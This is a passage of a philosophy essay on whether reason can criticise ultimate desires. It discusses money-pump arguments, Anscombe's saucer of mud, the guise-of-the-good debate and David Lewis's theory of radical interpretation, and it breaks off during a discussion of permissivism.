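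Continuity has odder results. Suppose a woman would enjoy a drive in the country more than an afternoon at home, but won't accept any risk, however small, of killing a stranger for the drive. She violates Continuity because she considers no gamble between the drive and the stranger's death better than staying home. It is strange that she counts as irrational under the axioms when the mud collector does not. Gustafsson defends all four axioms but admits that his argument for Continuity is the weakest.

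### The dean and the three contracts

His arguments for those three are money pumps, which are meant to show that anyone who breaks an axiom could end up paying for something she could have kept for free. In his opening example, derived from one published in 1955, a dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays so much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle.

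The dean charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to return to the full professorship. She has paid $60 to end up with the contract she started with, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

The money pump argument doesn't depend on the dean's greed. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) describes a kindly ice cream seller who lets his customers decide how small a fee to pay. A customer with cyclic preferences still ends up poorer and better off in no respect. The argument doesn't depend on money either. Gustafsson notes that it isn't irrational to lose money freely if you don't want it. If a mud collector had cyclic preferences, the dean would have to charge her in mud. So the argument doesn't assume a view about what is worth having, and a Humean can use it.

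But the academic can protect herself by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly three offers. If she held the associate contract, she would pay to swap it for the full one, so accepting the second offer would leave her with the full contract. She prefers the assistant contract to the full one, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

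Gustafsson replies that other pumps work on people who think ahead, and one of them can be built from the same contracts. The dean first offers to settle the matter now and let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate professorship at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer the assistant professorship at no charge. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant contract. At the second offer, her real choice would therefore be between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That makes her real choice now one between the associate professorship and the full one minus $20. She pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

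She could just say no three times, as a resolute person, who makes a plan and sticks to it, would. A post on LessWrong, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, observes that even Gustafsson's improved pumps assume that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier plans. Gustafsson accepts this assumption and argues against resoluteness. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), agrees that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, but he doubts that being exploitable proves anyone irrational.

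The main objection to the argument, which Levy presses in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, is that someone can escape the exploitation without changing the preferences that were supposed to be irrational. If the academic resolves to refuse every offer, or never meets a dean like this one, she keeps her money but her preferences are still circular. If they were irrational before, they still are, so losing money can't be what makes them irrational and is at most a symptom of their irrationality.

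One could say instead that the fault shows up when all three contracts are on the desk, since whichever she picks, she prefers another. That seems to describe her trouble correctly, but a defender of cyclic preferences will answer that preferences between pairs were never meant to settle a choice among three. The ban on cycles may be more obvious than any argument for it.

### Maurice's holiday

Another LessWrong post, *a confusion about preference orderings*, points out that the pumps also depend on past trades making no difference to how much the person wants what is now on offer. A full professorship that the academic has fought to recover may mean more to her than the one she was first given. If so, she has paid her $60 for something new rather than for the same thing she started with.

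Broome turned this kind of move into an argument against moderate Humeanism. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to going mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. That looks like a plain violation of Transitivity. But Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, recounts the explanation Maurice gives. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, so he prefers home to Rome and Rome to the mountains. But if he stayed at home after someone had offered him the mountains, he would be a coward. (Going to Rome instead would merely be cultured.)

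So Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and his preferences contain no cycle. He ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, then Rome, then the mountains, and staying at home after turning down the mountains last.

It is hard to object to this in every case, because sensible people make such distinctions all the time. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, repeats Amartya Sen's example of a guest who chooses between two desserts and leaves the other for his hostess. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. He isn't confused, because taking the big apple and leaving his hostess the small one is a different act from taking it and leaving her the orange.

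But anyone can make this move, and Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" If we describe every option as "this one, when that was the alternative", Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in more than one preference, so it no longer constrains his choices. The second mud collector can do something similar with Independence, by saying that ending up with nothing after turning down three guaranteed saucers is worse than ending up with nothing when none were guaranteed. If all such distinctions are allowed, the axioms forbid almost no pattern of choice. Adrian Piper makes the related complaint in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that a charitable observer can always explain someone's seemingly intransitive choices by saying that her tastes changed between them.

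Broome considers two ways of stopping this. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people draw whatever distinctions they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. He thinks the two are nearly equivalent. Both imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

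Broome's remedy is hard to apply. He says that a difference justifies a preference if it affects how good the outcome is, so if staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice's preference is justified. Filipović asks about a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice but would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in a way that counts, we need to know whether the value of staying at home has changed. That seems to depend on whether he is entitled to treat the two cases differently, which is what we were trying to find out. Broome's test therefore needs a theory of what is good before anyone can use it, but this doesn't show that a Humean can do without the test.

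### Dreier's reply

James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), tries to defend the moderate Humean by making the consistency of Maurice's preferences depend on what Maurice cares about. Maurice may prefer the mountains to home because it matters to him that the mountains were the alternative. If so, he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering, and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, he is irrational. Transitivity can then rule out some combinations of preferences again, without Dreier having to say that any preference is irrational in itself.

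Nobody could give Maurice the choice that Dreier asks about, because if he is choosing between home and the mountains, he isn't turning down Rome. Broome calls preferences between things that a person could choose between "practical", and concludes that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences. Dreier can accept this. Two people might make all the same choices but differ in whether they are rational, because only one of them cares about cowardice. This would be awkward for an economist who thinks that preferences are just dispositions to choose, but Lewis, for one, thought that behaviour doesn't settle what people want. And people do have preferences about things they can't choose, as when a woman wishes she had been an only child.

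Mamou objects that Dreier's question doesn't always pick out the right people. His example is Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick. She has no special liking for staying at home after turning down Rome, and she'd still rather ski. So she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Asking her about Rome instead would meet this objection, since Rome is the option that changes with the alternative. Mamou replies that this asks a lot of agents, who would have to check every such comparison before calling themselves rational. But they don't need to check in advance, as long as they have the preferences that would make sense of their choices.

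A harder case for Dreier is Filipović's investor, Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb says he only wants the highest return, but he hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. If he only wants the return, the two ways of buying Fiat are the same to him, and Dreier can call his preferences inconsistent. But if he cares, for its own sake, about which other share was on offer, Dreier has to say that he is consistent. Most people would find that hard to believe, and Broome would say that reason requires Herb to be indifferent between the two ways of buying Fiat. But a Humean who has already accepted the mud collector shouldn't be much troubled by Herb.

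### Nozick's extra conditions

Robert Nozick thought that a theory of rational preference could go further than the axioms without listing the things worth wanting. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) he proposed 23 conditions. Some concern desires about one's own desires, as when someone wants cake and also wants not to want it. Others concern where desires come from, since a person who learns what made her want something may wish that it hadn't. One comes closer to restricting the content of desires. Nozick held that it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason at all, because only the living can make rational choices.

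Under these conditions, many people who satisfy the axioms would count as irrational, but most of them already have some other desire that conflicts with the one in question. The cake eater's two desires conflict, though this doesn't settle which she should give up. The mud collector has no such conflict. She is glad that she wants mud, because wanting it leads her to acquire more. If she found out that a blow to the head had caused the desire, she would mind only if the blow had left her with fewer saucers. She also wants to stay alive so that she can keep collecting. The condition about death does rule out a desire because of its object, but it needs further argument, since it isn't clear why someone with no other preferences should want to go on being able to choose.

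### What a procedural theory can criticise

A purely procedural theory can still constrain choices. *Rational choice* counts a person's choices as rational if any outcome she could reach through a series of them is one she would have chosen had all the possible outcomes been offered at once. The academic who pays the dean $20 to keep her own contract fails this test, because she wouldn't choose the full professorship minus $20 if she could have the full professorship without paying. The paper claims only "weak but non-vacuous constraints on choices over ends", and even these depend on some way of deciding when two outcomes count as the same. If the Humean decides this by what the person herself cares about, as Dreier does, the theory can show that she is failing by her own standards, but not that she cares about the wrong things.

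Broome's alternative could restrict many more preferences than Herb's preferences about shares. The mud collector prefers owning five saucers to owning four. If an extra saucer doesn't make that preference rational, then reason requires her to be indifferent, and she has nothing left to maximise. If the preference is rational just because she wants the extra saucer, then Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen makes his preference rational too, and the requirement of indifference no longer forbids anything.

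## Can someone want a saucer of mud for its own sake?

The mud collector breaks no rule of rational choice, but so far we know little more about her than that she ranks prospects by the number of saucers they would bring. One may doubt whether anyone could really want mud like that. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe invites people who think that a person can want anything at all to tell someone "I want a saucer of mud" or "I want a twig of mountain ash". The listener will probably ask what for. If the speaker says that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it, the listener will try to find out what is desirable about it, unless he guesses that this is a philosophical example or dismisses the speaker as mad. Perhaps it is a symbol, or the speaker finds it delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. Anscombe calls it "fair nonsense" for the speaker to reply that he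 needn't say what is desirable about mud, because philosophers have taught that anything can be an object of desire and he merely happens to want it.

### Where the questions stop

Anscombe is talking about wanting that shows itself in trying to get the thing. That excludes idle wishes, and she also sets aside the "I want" of a screaming child. She doesn't deny that people sometimes do things for no particular reason, such as tapping a gong as they walk past it, but she thinks this explanation doesn't always make sense. If a man carefully spread all his green books out on the roof and told us he had no particular reason, we wouldn't understand him, though she says this isn't because the language forbids his words.

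In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling illustrates how an explanation normally ends. A farmer tells us he is going to market to buy a Jersey cow. When we ask what he wants the cow for, he says that any farm like his could do with one. We may know too little about farming to see why, but it would be absurd to ask what he wants with something he could do with. Anscombe calls a description that ends the questioning in this way a desirability characterisation, because it shows what the person sees as good in the thing. "It's pleasant" and "it's healthy" are other examples.

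If someone explains a desire by naming something else he wants, we can ask why he wants that too, so eventually he has to say what is good about something. The man who says he wants mud says he has no such answer. Anscombe compares the link between wanting and good to the link between judging and truth. Someone who claimed to judge that it was raining, but said he had no view on whether that was true, would not be judging anything. Likewise, she thinks, someone who sees nothing good in mud doesn't want it.

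Anscombe allows that someone can want a thing that isn't good. A man who buys a useless tonic because he believes it will cure him still wants it. But she adds, as Bond (1981) emphasises in *On Desiring the Desirable*, that the good he sees in it "must really be one of the many forms of good". Health is one, even though the tonic doesn't provide it. Without this condition her argument would fail, because someone could say that the good of a saucer of mud is that it's muddy.

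So Anscombe needs some account of what the forms of good are. She gives examples rather than a list, and some are very permissive. In one, a Nazi who is about to die explains that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe counts this as a desirability characterisation. She says other people can still attack his reasoning, but they can't sensibly ask what he wants to do the befitting thing *for*. The mud collector might then say that it befits a collector to own one more saucer. We would probably refuse to accept this, because we know what Nazis admired, vile as it was, but have no idea why anyone would admire a large collection of mud. If that is the difference, we are deciding what counts as a form of good by asking what we can make sense of, so the forms of good don't explain why wanting mud is unintelligible.

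The test is even easier to pass when the person enjoys what he wants. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on lawns. Rawls says that we would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic fear of company. But if the man simply enjoys counting grass, enjoys nothing else and can't change, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him and that a rational plan for his life will centre on it. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but the case is no objection to Anscombe. Because the man enjoys counting, she could agree that his desire is intelligible without agreeing that counting grass is good for him. A counterexample would need a man who still counts grass but takes no pleasure in it.

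### The guise of the good

Views like Anscombe's have a long history. The medieval schoolmen had a slogan that whatever is desired is desired under the guise of the good, and Schueler, in a review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, finds similar claims in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Kant and Davidson. Archer (2013) explains in *The Rational Significance of Desire* that some recent defenders of the thesis have given up the claim about desires and say only that intentional action aims at the good.

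They also disagree about what it is to see something as good. If it means judging that the thing is good, the thesis looks false, since a man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette he judges worthless. In *Appearances of the Good*, Sergio Tenenbaum says instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. A stick half in water can look bent to someone who knows it's straight, and the cigarette might similarly look good to the man who judges it worthless.

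Warren Quinn's radio example, in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), is one of the best-known arguments that desires must involve something like this to justify what people do. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and he has no further purpose. By Michael Smith's test, this state counts as a desire, because it persists when he sees that a radio is off and tends to make him turn it on.

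Quinn argues that the man's disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason to turn one on, even when doing so would be no trouble. It causes him to reach for the switch but doesn't make reaching for it sensible. If resisting were painful, he would have a reason to give in, but that reason would be the expected relief, not the urge itself. Quinn is arguing against anyone who holds both that desires are dispositions to act and that desires make actions rational. If a bare disposition can't justify turning on radios, it is hard to see how another one could justify listening to music. He concludes that when our desires do give us reasons, it is because we see something good in what we want.

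A Humean can reply that ordinary desires involve much more than a tendency to act. People who want something look forward to it, keep noticing chances to get it and are disappointed when they fail. The man with the radios would seem more like them if he looked forward to turning on radios and was disappointed when he couldn't. But these are just more dispositions, and it isn't obvious why adding them would make turning on a radio any more sensible. The Humean may have to say that our deepest desires are no better supported than the radio man's and that we're wrong to expect more. Archer comes close to this view, arguing that desires do guide action, by selecting among the things a person might do, but that nobody has established that they are more rational guides than flipping a coin.

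Quinn's example doesn't help Anscombe show that nobody could want a saucer of mud for its own sake. The example works only if a man could have the pointless aim it describes and act on it, and Quinn denies only that he has a reason to.

### Wanting what is bad

Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, names Rosalind Hursthouse, Kieran Setiya, Michael Stocker and David Velleman as leading critics of the thesis. Kirwin suggests that all four are motivated by the idea that human action is often less straightforward than the thesis implies.

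In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Stocker describes people who become tired, depressed or despairing and stop wanting things they still believe to be good. One is a politician who used to work for suffering people all over the world and now cares only about his family and friends, though he knows he could still help the others. These cases count against the claim that people want whatever they see as good. In the encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013) attributes that claim only to a more radical version of the thesis, and Anscombe explicitly rejects it. She thinks people must see some good in what they want, but they needn't want everything they see good in. Stocker's other cases are more of a threat to her view, because they involve people who are furious, envious or humiliated and sometimes want to hurt someone, and the harm itself seems to attract them.

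Velleman's argument in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) is more theoretical. He complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who never does anything without seeing some value in it. He accepts that to desire something is to regard it as to be brought about, and that we could call this regarding it as good, but he denies that it amounts to a judgement of its value. Someone who daydreams that she has won a prize regards it as true, in a sense, that she has won, but she isn't judging that she has, because she isn't trying to get it right. Beliefs are judgements because people adjust them to the evidence. If desires were judgements of value, people would similarly have to adjust them to what is really worth bringing about, and Velleman sees no reason to think that they must. He thinks people do adjust their desires to what they can get, since a person can wish for something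 impossible or hope that something has already happened, but can't desire either. He concludes that desire aims at the attainable, and that it justifies an action no more than a fantasy does.

The comparison with fantasy seems too strong. Hume stops longing for the fruit when someone convinces him that it tastes bad, and many desires fade in this way when people learn what the thing is like. But people can keep craving something after learning that there is nothing good about it much more easily than they can keep believing something after learning that it's false. Velleman is probably right that responding to value isn't part of what makes a state a desire, even if most human desires do respond to it. If the object of a desire only has to look attainable, then someone can desire a saucer of mud.

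Velleman and Anscombe disagree most clearly about Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good". *All for the Good* (Oderberg, 2015) traces the modern debate to Anscombe's remarks on him. Anscombe thinks Satan could make himself intelligible. Asked what is good about being bad, he could answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that choosing evil keeps his will free. Anscombe counts this liberty as a form of good. Velleman finds this Satan rather sappy, because he still loves the good and merely has unusual opinions about where to find it. Velleman thinks a properly satanic agent would want what he correctly believes isn't worth wanting.

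Augustine thought he had once done something similar. When he was a boy, he and his friends stole some pears that they didn't want to eat and ended up throwing to pigs. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* sets out his suspicion that he stole them just because stealing was wrong. He also says that he would never have done it alone, so perhaps he was enjoying the company. Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, distinguishes doing something because it is bad from being attracted by the features that make it bad. A boy may find the defiance in a theft exciting, even though it may also be part of what makes the theft wrong. Raz argues that, so far as people can act under the guise of the bad, this is compatible with the guise of the good.

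But the more freely a defender uses replies like these, the less the thesis excludes. If being excited by something counts as seeing good in it, then perhaps being attracted to it in any way does too, and the thesis doesn't exclude the man who wants mud. If seeing good in something requires more than excitement, then some of Stocker's spiteful people probably see no good in what they want, even though they are not hard to understand.

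In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya objects to the idea that people must see their reasons as good ones. Someone may stay in the pub because his friends are there, and know that this is why he's staying, without thinking that it counts in favour of staying. On Setiya's view, that is enough for acting on a reason. An Anscombean might say that the man must at least find his own conduct intelligible. That seems right, but knowing why he is staying may be enough to make it intelligible to him. Gregory notes that even Velleman seems to accept that people do only what they think they have reason to do, while denying that they must see it as good.

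### Impossible, compulsive or unexplained?

One might say that anyone who behaved as though he wanted mud for its own sake would be in the grip of a compulsion. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, defends a version of this view about Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor had imagined the gods taking pity on him and implanting a substance that gave him an impulse to roll stones, so that his punishment became exactly what he wanted. Platts replies that they have given him a drive and not a desire, because as far as we know he just rolls stones. A Sisyphus who rolled stones to appease the gods would also try anything else he thought might appease them. He would stop if he came to believe that they were dead, and if he were exhausted he might break his wrist "accidentally" to get a rest.

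That seems right about this Sisyphus and probably about the man with the radios, but the mud collector isn't like them. She will accept three saucers now instead of five if it means getting ten next week, and she will stop digging if she learns there's better mud across the river. She is also glad to have the desire, which people with compulsions usually aren't. Platts thinks people can plan this flexibly only because they have some idea of what is desirable about their goal. But the collector seems to need only to know what her goal is. If she wants as many saucers of mud as possible, she can compare plans by how many saucers each would get her, whether or not she sees anything good in having them.

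Platts also admits that a person can have a genuine desire without being able to say what is good about its object. Suppose someone studying a foreign community begins to feel drawn to one of its rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. He sees it as somehow desirable but can't yet explain how. Platts thinks many of our own desires are like this, as when a man away from home kisses a photograph of his wife. So a person's failure to produce a desirability characterisation doesn't show that he has no desire. Platts would say there must be something good about the object for him to discover, but we couldn't tell this just by questioning him.

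Gosling's example of breakfast suggests that people sometimes want a thing without seeing any good in it. A man on holiday walks round a small town looking for somewhere to have breakfast. If we ask him what the good of breakfast is, the question may never have occurred to him. He might agree that breakfast is enjoyable or keeps him going until lunch, but he didn't have these justifications in mind when he set out. He simply always has breakfast. Gosling suspects that familiarity is also why nobody finds it odd when people pursue health or pleasure. If he's right, wanting a saucer of mud baffles us partly because nobody we know wants one. An Anscombean can say that breakfast is at least the sort of thing in which a person could find some good on reflection, but that is a weaker requirement than actually seeing some good in it.

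So Anscombe's argument seems to show that we lack an explanation of the desire for mud, not that the desire is impossible. When a human being tells us that he wants a saucer of mud and sees nothing in it, we have good grounds for suspecting that he is joking or that he does see something in it. To conclude that nobody could have the desire, Anscombe would need the further premise that a state counts as wanting only if other people could make sense of it. David Lewis, who also uses the mud example, has a theory of belief and desire that could supply something like that premise.

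Even if Anscombe is right, it doesn't follow that reason can criticise ultimate ends, because there would then be no desire for mud to criticise. Platts says that if the man has only a drive, it can't be irrational either, because a drive has no content for reason to assess. Hume thought roughly the same about passions in general. The Nazi's desire certainly exists, and it is the one most people would most like to condemn, but it passes Anscombe's test.

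## Why did David Lewis think some desires are unintelligible?

David Lewis agreed with Anscombe about the saucer of mud, but his argument rests on a general theory of belief and desire, not on the guise of the good.

Lewis asks us to suppose that we know every physical fact about an ordinary man called Karl, including how his brain works, what has happened around him, how he has moved and how he would have moved in other circumstances. We don't know what he believes or wants, or what his words mean. Elliott calls the task of deriving Karl's beliefs and desires from these facts the problem of radical interpretation. Asking Karl would only give us more physical facts, about the sounds he makes. The problem is to say what makes it true that Karl wants one thing and not another.

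### Matching states to their causes and effects

Lewis begins with folk psychology, the shared understanding that lets people predict and explain one another. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he compares it to our knowledge of grammar, which we use all the time but can't easily put into words. In folk psychology, every mental state has a typical causal role. Pain, for instance, tends to stop people attending fully to anything else. Lewis identifies pain with whatever state of a person's brain typically occupies the whole of pain's role.

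Beliefs and desires are harder to identify in this way because they produce behaviour only in combination, so Lewis prefers to interpret a person's whole system of beliefs and desires at once. As Elliott explains, Lewis compares giving contents to mental states with giving numbers to temperatures. We use numbers because the relations between them match the relations between temperatures, not because the number 20 is inside the warm water. Similarly, we can use "wants coffee" to keep track of what a brain state tends to cause.

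Lewis calls the rules for this matching "principles of fit". If a state is an intention to raise one's hand, it should typically cause the hand to go up. If a state is typically caused by round things in front of Karl's eyes, it is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, and it should typically lead him to believe that something round is there.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives an exact version for a simplified subject. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might be, including everything the subject will never find out. An interpretation consists of two functions:

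- C gives each world a probability. It represents how the subject is disposed to form beliefs, so that after evidence E the subject's beliefs are C conditionalised on E.
- V gives each world a number for how desirable it is. It represents the subject's basic values.

The score of a piece of behaviour B after evidence E is its expected utility, worked out over the worlds where E and B are both true:

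score of B after E = the sum of C(w) × V(w), divided by the sum of C(w)

C and V rationalise B if no alternative scores higher. They fit the subject if whatever evidence he might receive would put him in a state that causes behaviour they rationalise. Fit therefore depends on the evidence he might receive as well as the evidence he does. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even though no circus ever comes to town, because he would run if he saw a clown.

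### The exchange argument

Lewis proves that fit cannot settle what a subject believes and wants. Two worlds are equivalent, in the sense used here, if the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Suppose a woman sends money to a distant charity and never learns what became of it. In one world, the money feeds a village. In another, the charity is a front and the money pays for poisoning the village. These worlds are equivalent because everything she ever sees, hears, says or does is the same in both.

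A sensible interpretation might give the two worlds the values in the middle column. The right-hand column exchanges them.

| | Sensible interpretation | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The money feeds the village | C = 0.45, V = 10 | C = 0.05, V = −10 |
| The money poisons the village | C = 0.05, V = −10 | C = 0.45, V = 10 |

The total probability of the pair is 0.5 in both columns. The average value in the middle column is (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10)) ÷ 0.5 = 8. The right-hand column has the same two products in the opposite order, so its average is also 8. Suppose that the remaining probability belongs to worlds where she keeps the money, all with a value of 0. Sending the money then has a value of 8 and keeping it a value of 0 on either interpretation. But on the first, she wants to feed the village and is 90 per cent confident that the money she sends will do so, while on the second,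 she wants to poison the village and is 90 per cent confident that the money will do that.

The same thing happens for any evidence and any behaviour. Because the two worlds are alike in her evidence and behaviour, E and B are true together in both worlds or in neither. So the sums of C(w) × V(w) and of C(w) include both worlds or neither, and the exchange doesn't change them. Every possible action keeps its score, so if the sensible interpretation fits, the perverse one does too. We can repeat the exchange with as many equivalent pairs as we like, and Lewis points out that any decent world has equivalents in which everything the subject doesn't observe is horrible.

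Asking the woman what she wants doesn't help. If she says she hopes the villagers will eat well, her reply is more behaviour that the perverse interpretation rationalises equally well. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives a similar example, in which Mary orders mushroom soup but wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. She says she wants ordinary mushroom soup, but perhaps she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" means soup of that kind.

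Lewis admits that his simplifications are "dire". They leave out intentions, changes in basic values and people's limited grasp of logic, among other things. He conjectures that perverse interpretations would still fit if these were included.

The exchanges also preserve the total probability and the average value of each group of equivalent worlds, so they can introduce strange beliefs and desires only about things the subject never observes. A saucer of mud is easy to observe, so if Mary ordered soup because she wanted mud and thought the order would get her some, she would be disappointed when the soup came.

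But fit can't determine whether someone wants mud for its own sake. Everything the mud collector does fits the interpretation on which she values a world by the number of saucers of mud she owns. It also fits an interpretation on which she doesn't care about mud, but believes that each saucer she owns secretly spares a stranger a toothache, and values a world by the number of toothaches spared. We get this second interpretation by taking each group of equivalent worlds and moving all its probability to the worlds where the number of toothaches spared equals the number of saucers. Each group keeps its total probability and average value, so nothing she might do would count against the change. Lewis doesn't discuss this case, but his result implies that, in his simplified model, fit can't distinguish an ultimate end from an instrumental one if the further end can't be observed.

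### Three limits on what people believe and want

To choose among interpretations that fit equally well, Lewis adds what he calls principles of charity or humanity. They favour interpretations that give the subject attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life. These attitudes can include false beliefs, as we should expect if everyone around Karl has deceived him.

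*Reduction of Mind* lists three limits on how we can interpret people's beliefs and desires. The first concerns basic desires. Lewis grants that there may be no disputing about tastes but says, citing Anscombe, that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". The second concerns which hypotheses people find plausible before they have any evidence, and it makes it hard to interpret anyone as expecting emeralds to be grue. The third concerns what beliefs and desires can be about. Lewis's example is a supposed basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. People want long lives, and we should not interpret them as having this conditional desire instead.

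In the case of the woman and the charity, these limits easily rule out the perverse interpretation that she has a basic desire to poison strangers and thinks, for no reason, that her money will do so.

The mud collector is a harder case. If we interpret her as wanting mud for its own sake, we go against the presumption about basic desires, and if we interpret her as trying to spare strangers toothaches, we go against the presumption about plausibility, since she has no evidence that mud has this effect. With a real person, we would look for a more ordinary explanation, such as that she enjoys the feel of mud. But if she shows no sign of enjoyment and her other beliefs are sensible, the least strained interpretation may be that she just wants mud. Lewis doesn't say how to weigh the limits against each other. But since he calls them presumptions, he doesn't seem entitled to say that no behaviour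 could justify attributing a desire for mud.

### How to earn a strange intention

Lewis shows how evidence can overcome such a presumption when he discusses a puzzle from Saul Kripke's work on Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" is an operation that gives the same results as addition unless any of the numbers is over a million, in which case it always gives 5. (Lewis leaves the exact limit open.) If a student has never worked with numbers over a million, her correct answers fit both operations. Asking what she would do with larger numbers may not help, because she might put her homework aside and complain that it is too hard. We still think she intends to add, and the puzzle is to say why.

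Lewis thinks the naive answer is correct. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, and nothing in the student amounts to an intention to do something different. But this answer assumes that cases of adding really are more alike than cases of quadding. Lewis calls a property natural to the extent that the things that have it objectively resemble one another. Adding isn't perfectly natural, as having a certain electric charge might be, but it is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction" because it consists of doing one thing or another depending on the size of the numbers. So the student intends to add by default.

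Lewis allows that a person could still intend to quadd. He imagines someone who decides one day that it would be fun to tease philosophers by quadding from then on, says so to herself and resolves to do it. The interpretation on which she intends to add now fits badly with what she has said and thought, and this overcomes the presumption in its favour. A strange content therefore needs positive support that an ordinary one doesn't.

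It would be harder to acquire a basic desire for mud in this way. The woman who takes up quadding does it to have fun, which is an ordinary end. If someone resolved to start wanting mud for its own sake, she might only form an intention to act like a mud collector. To show that she wanted mud for its own sake, we would have to show that this interpretation is better than every one on which she wants it for something else.

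### Presumptions about a kind of creature

Lewis also assigns content to a person's inner state according to what that state typically does in creatures of the same kind. In one of his examples, which Elliott quotes, Karl might want fame because he is in a state that typically works as a desire for fame in people generally, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not give him that desire. So a man who behaves exactly as if he craved mud may not crave it. He may be in a state that is an ordinary desire in most people but has unusual effects in him.

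Folk psychology developed from observing human beings, and the presumption against craving mud is about them, so even if no human being could crave mud, some other creature might. Elliott thinks Lewis would doubtless have let Martians have different basic desires from ours. Lewis himself allows that folk psychology might apply to space aliens, and that states quite unlike ours might occupy its roles in them or in artificial intelligences.

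Lewis thinks a desire's content just is whatever content the best interpretation assigns it, and the principles of humanity help determine which interpretation is best. He therefore doesn't treat the principles as a psychological discovery that most people want fairly reasonable things, or as a rule of thumb for interpreters, because both ideas assume that desires already have contents before we apply the principles. Consider the perverse interpretation on which the woman who gives to charity secretly wishes to poison the village. If it goes against the principles and has nothing extra in its favour, it is false, and she has no such wish.

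The principles also don't give Karl advice about what to want. Lewis admits he stretches the word "rationality" to cover them, and says it doesn't matter what we call them. In a 1993 letter that Elliott quotes, he says that folk psychology introduces a "(descriptive!)" distinction between more and less rational, and then predicts that people will be rational to some extent. Someone who wanted mud would be an exception to a presumption about people, but wouldn't have disobeyed an instruction.

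The unintelligibility of craving mud may then be just a matter of words. Elliott compares the principles of humanity to the choice of a unit and a zero point for a temperature scale. We learn nothing about the weather by choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit, and perhaps we learn nothing about a person by refusing to call their state a craving for mud. Lewis could reasonably reply that folk psychology gives the word "desire" its meaning and there is no other standard to appeal to. But this doesn't show that nothing could behave exactly like the mud collector, only, at most, that we should describe such a creature differently.

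### Does the theory make everyone perfectly rational?

Buchanan and Dogramaci raise a different problem in *Representation and Rationality*. They take Lewis to hold that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires would make him as rational as possible, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. They then ask whether a body of evidence always makes exactly one set of beliefs rational for a person. Philosophers who think it does accept uniqueness, while permissivists think it sometimes allows more than one. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that either view creates a problem for Lewis.

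Suppose first that permissivism is true. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence permits him either to believe that the next one will be green or to suspend judgement. We can imagine a bold Karl, who believes it, and a cautious Karl, who suspends judgement. They like green and blue emeralds equally. Both go looking for another emerald, the bold Karl because he expects to find a green one and the cautious Karl because he might find either colour. Buchanan and Dogramaci stipulate that the two Karls also share all their other dispositions to act. If so, neither evidence nor action can explain why they differ in belief.

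But it is hard to see how they could share them all if they also share all their desires. Suppose a stranger offers, for a small fee, to give each of them a loaf of bread if the next emerald is green. The bold Karl should be willing to pay more. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow a Lewisian to consider what Karl would do if he saw something new, so they should allow this test.

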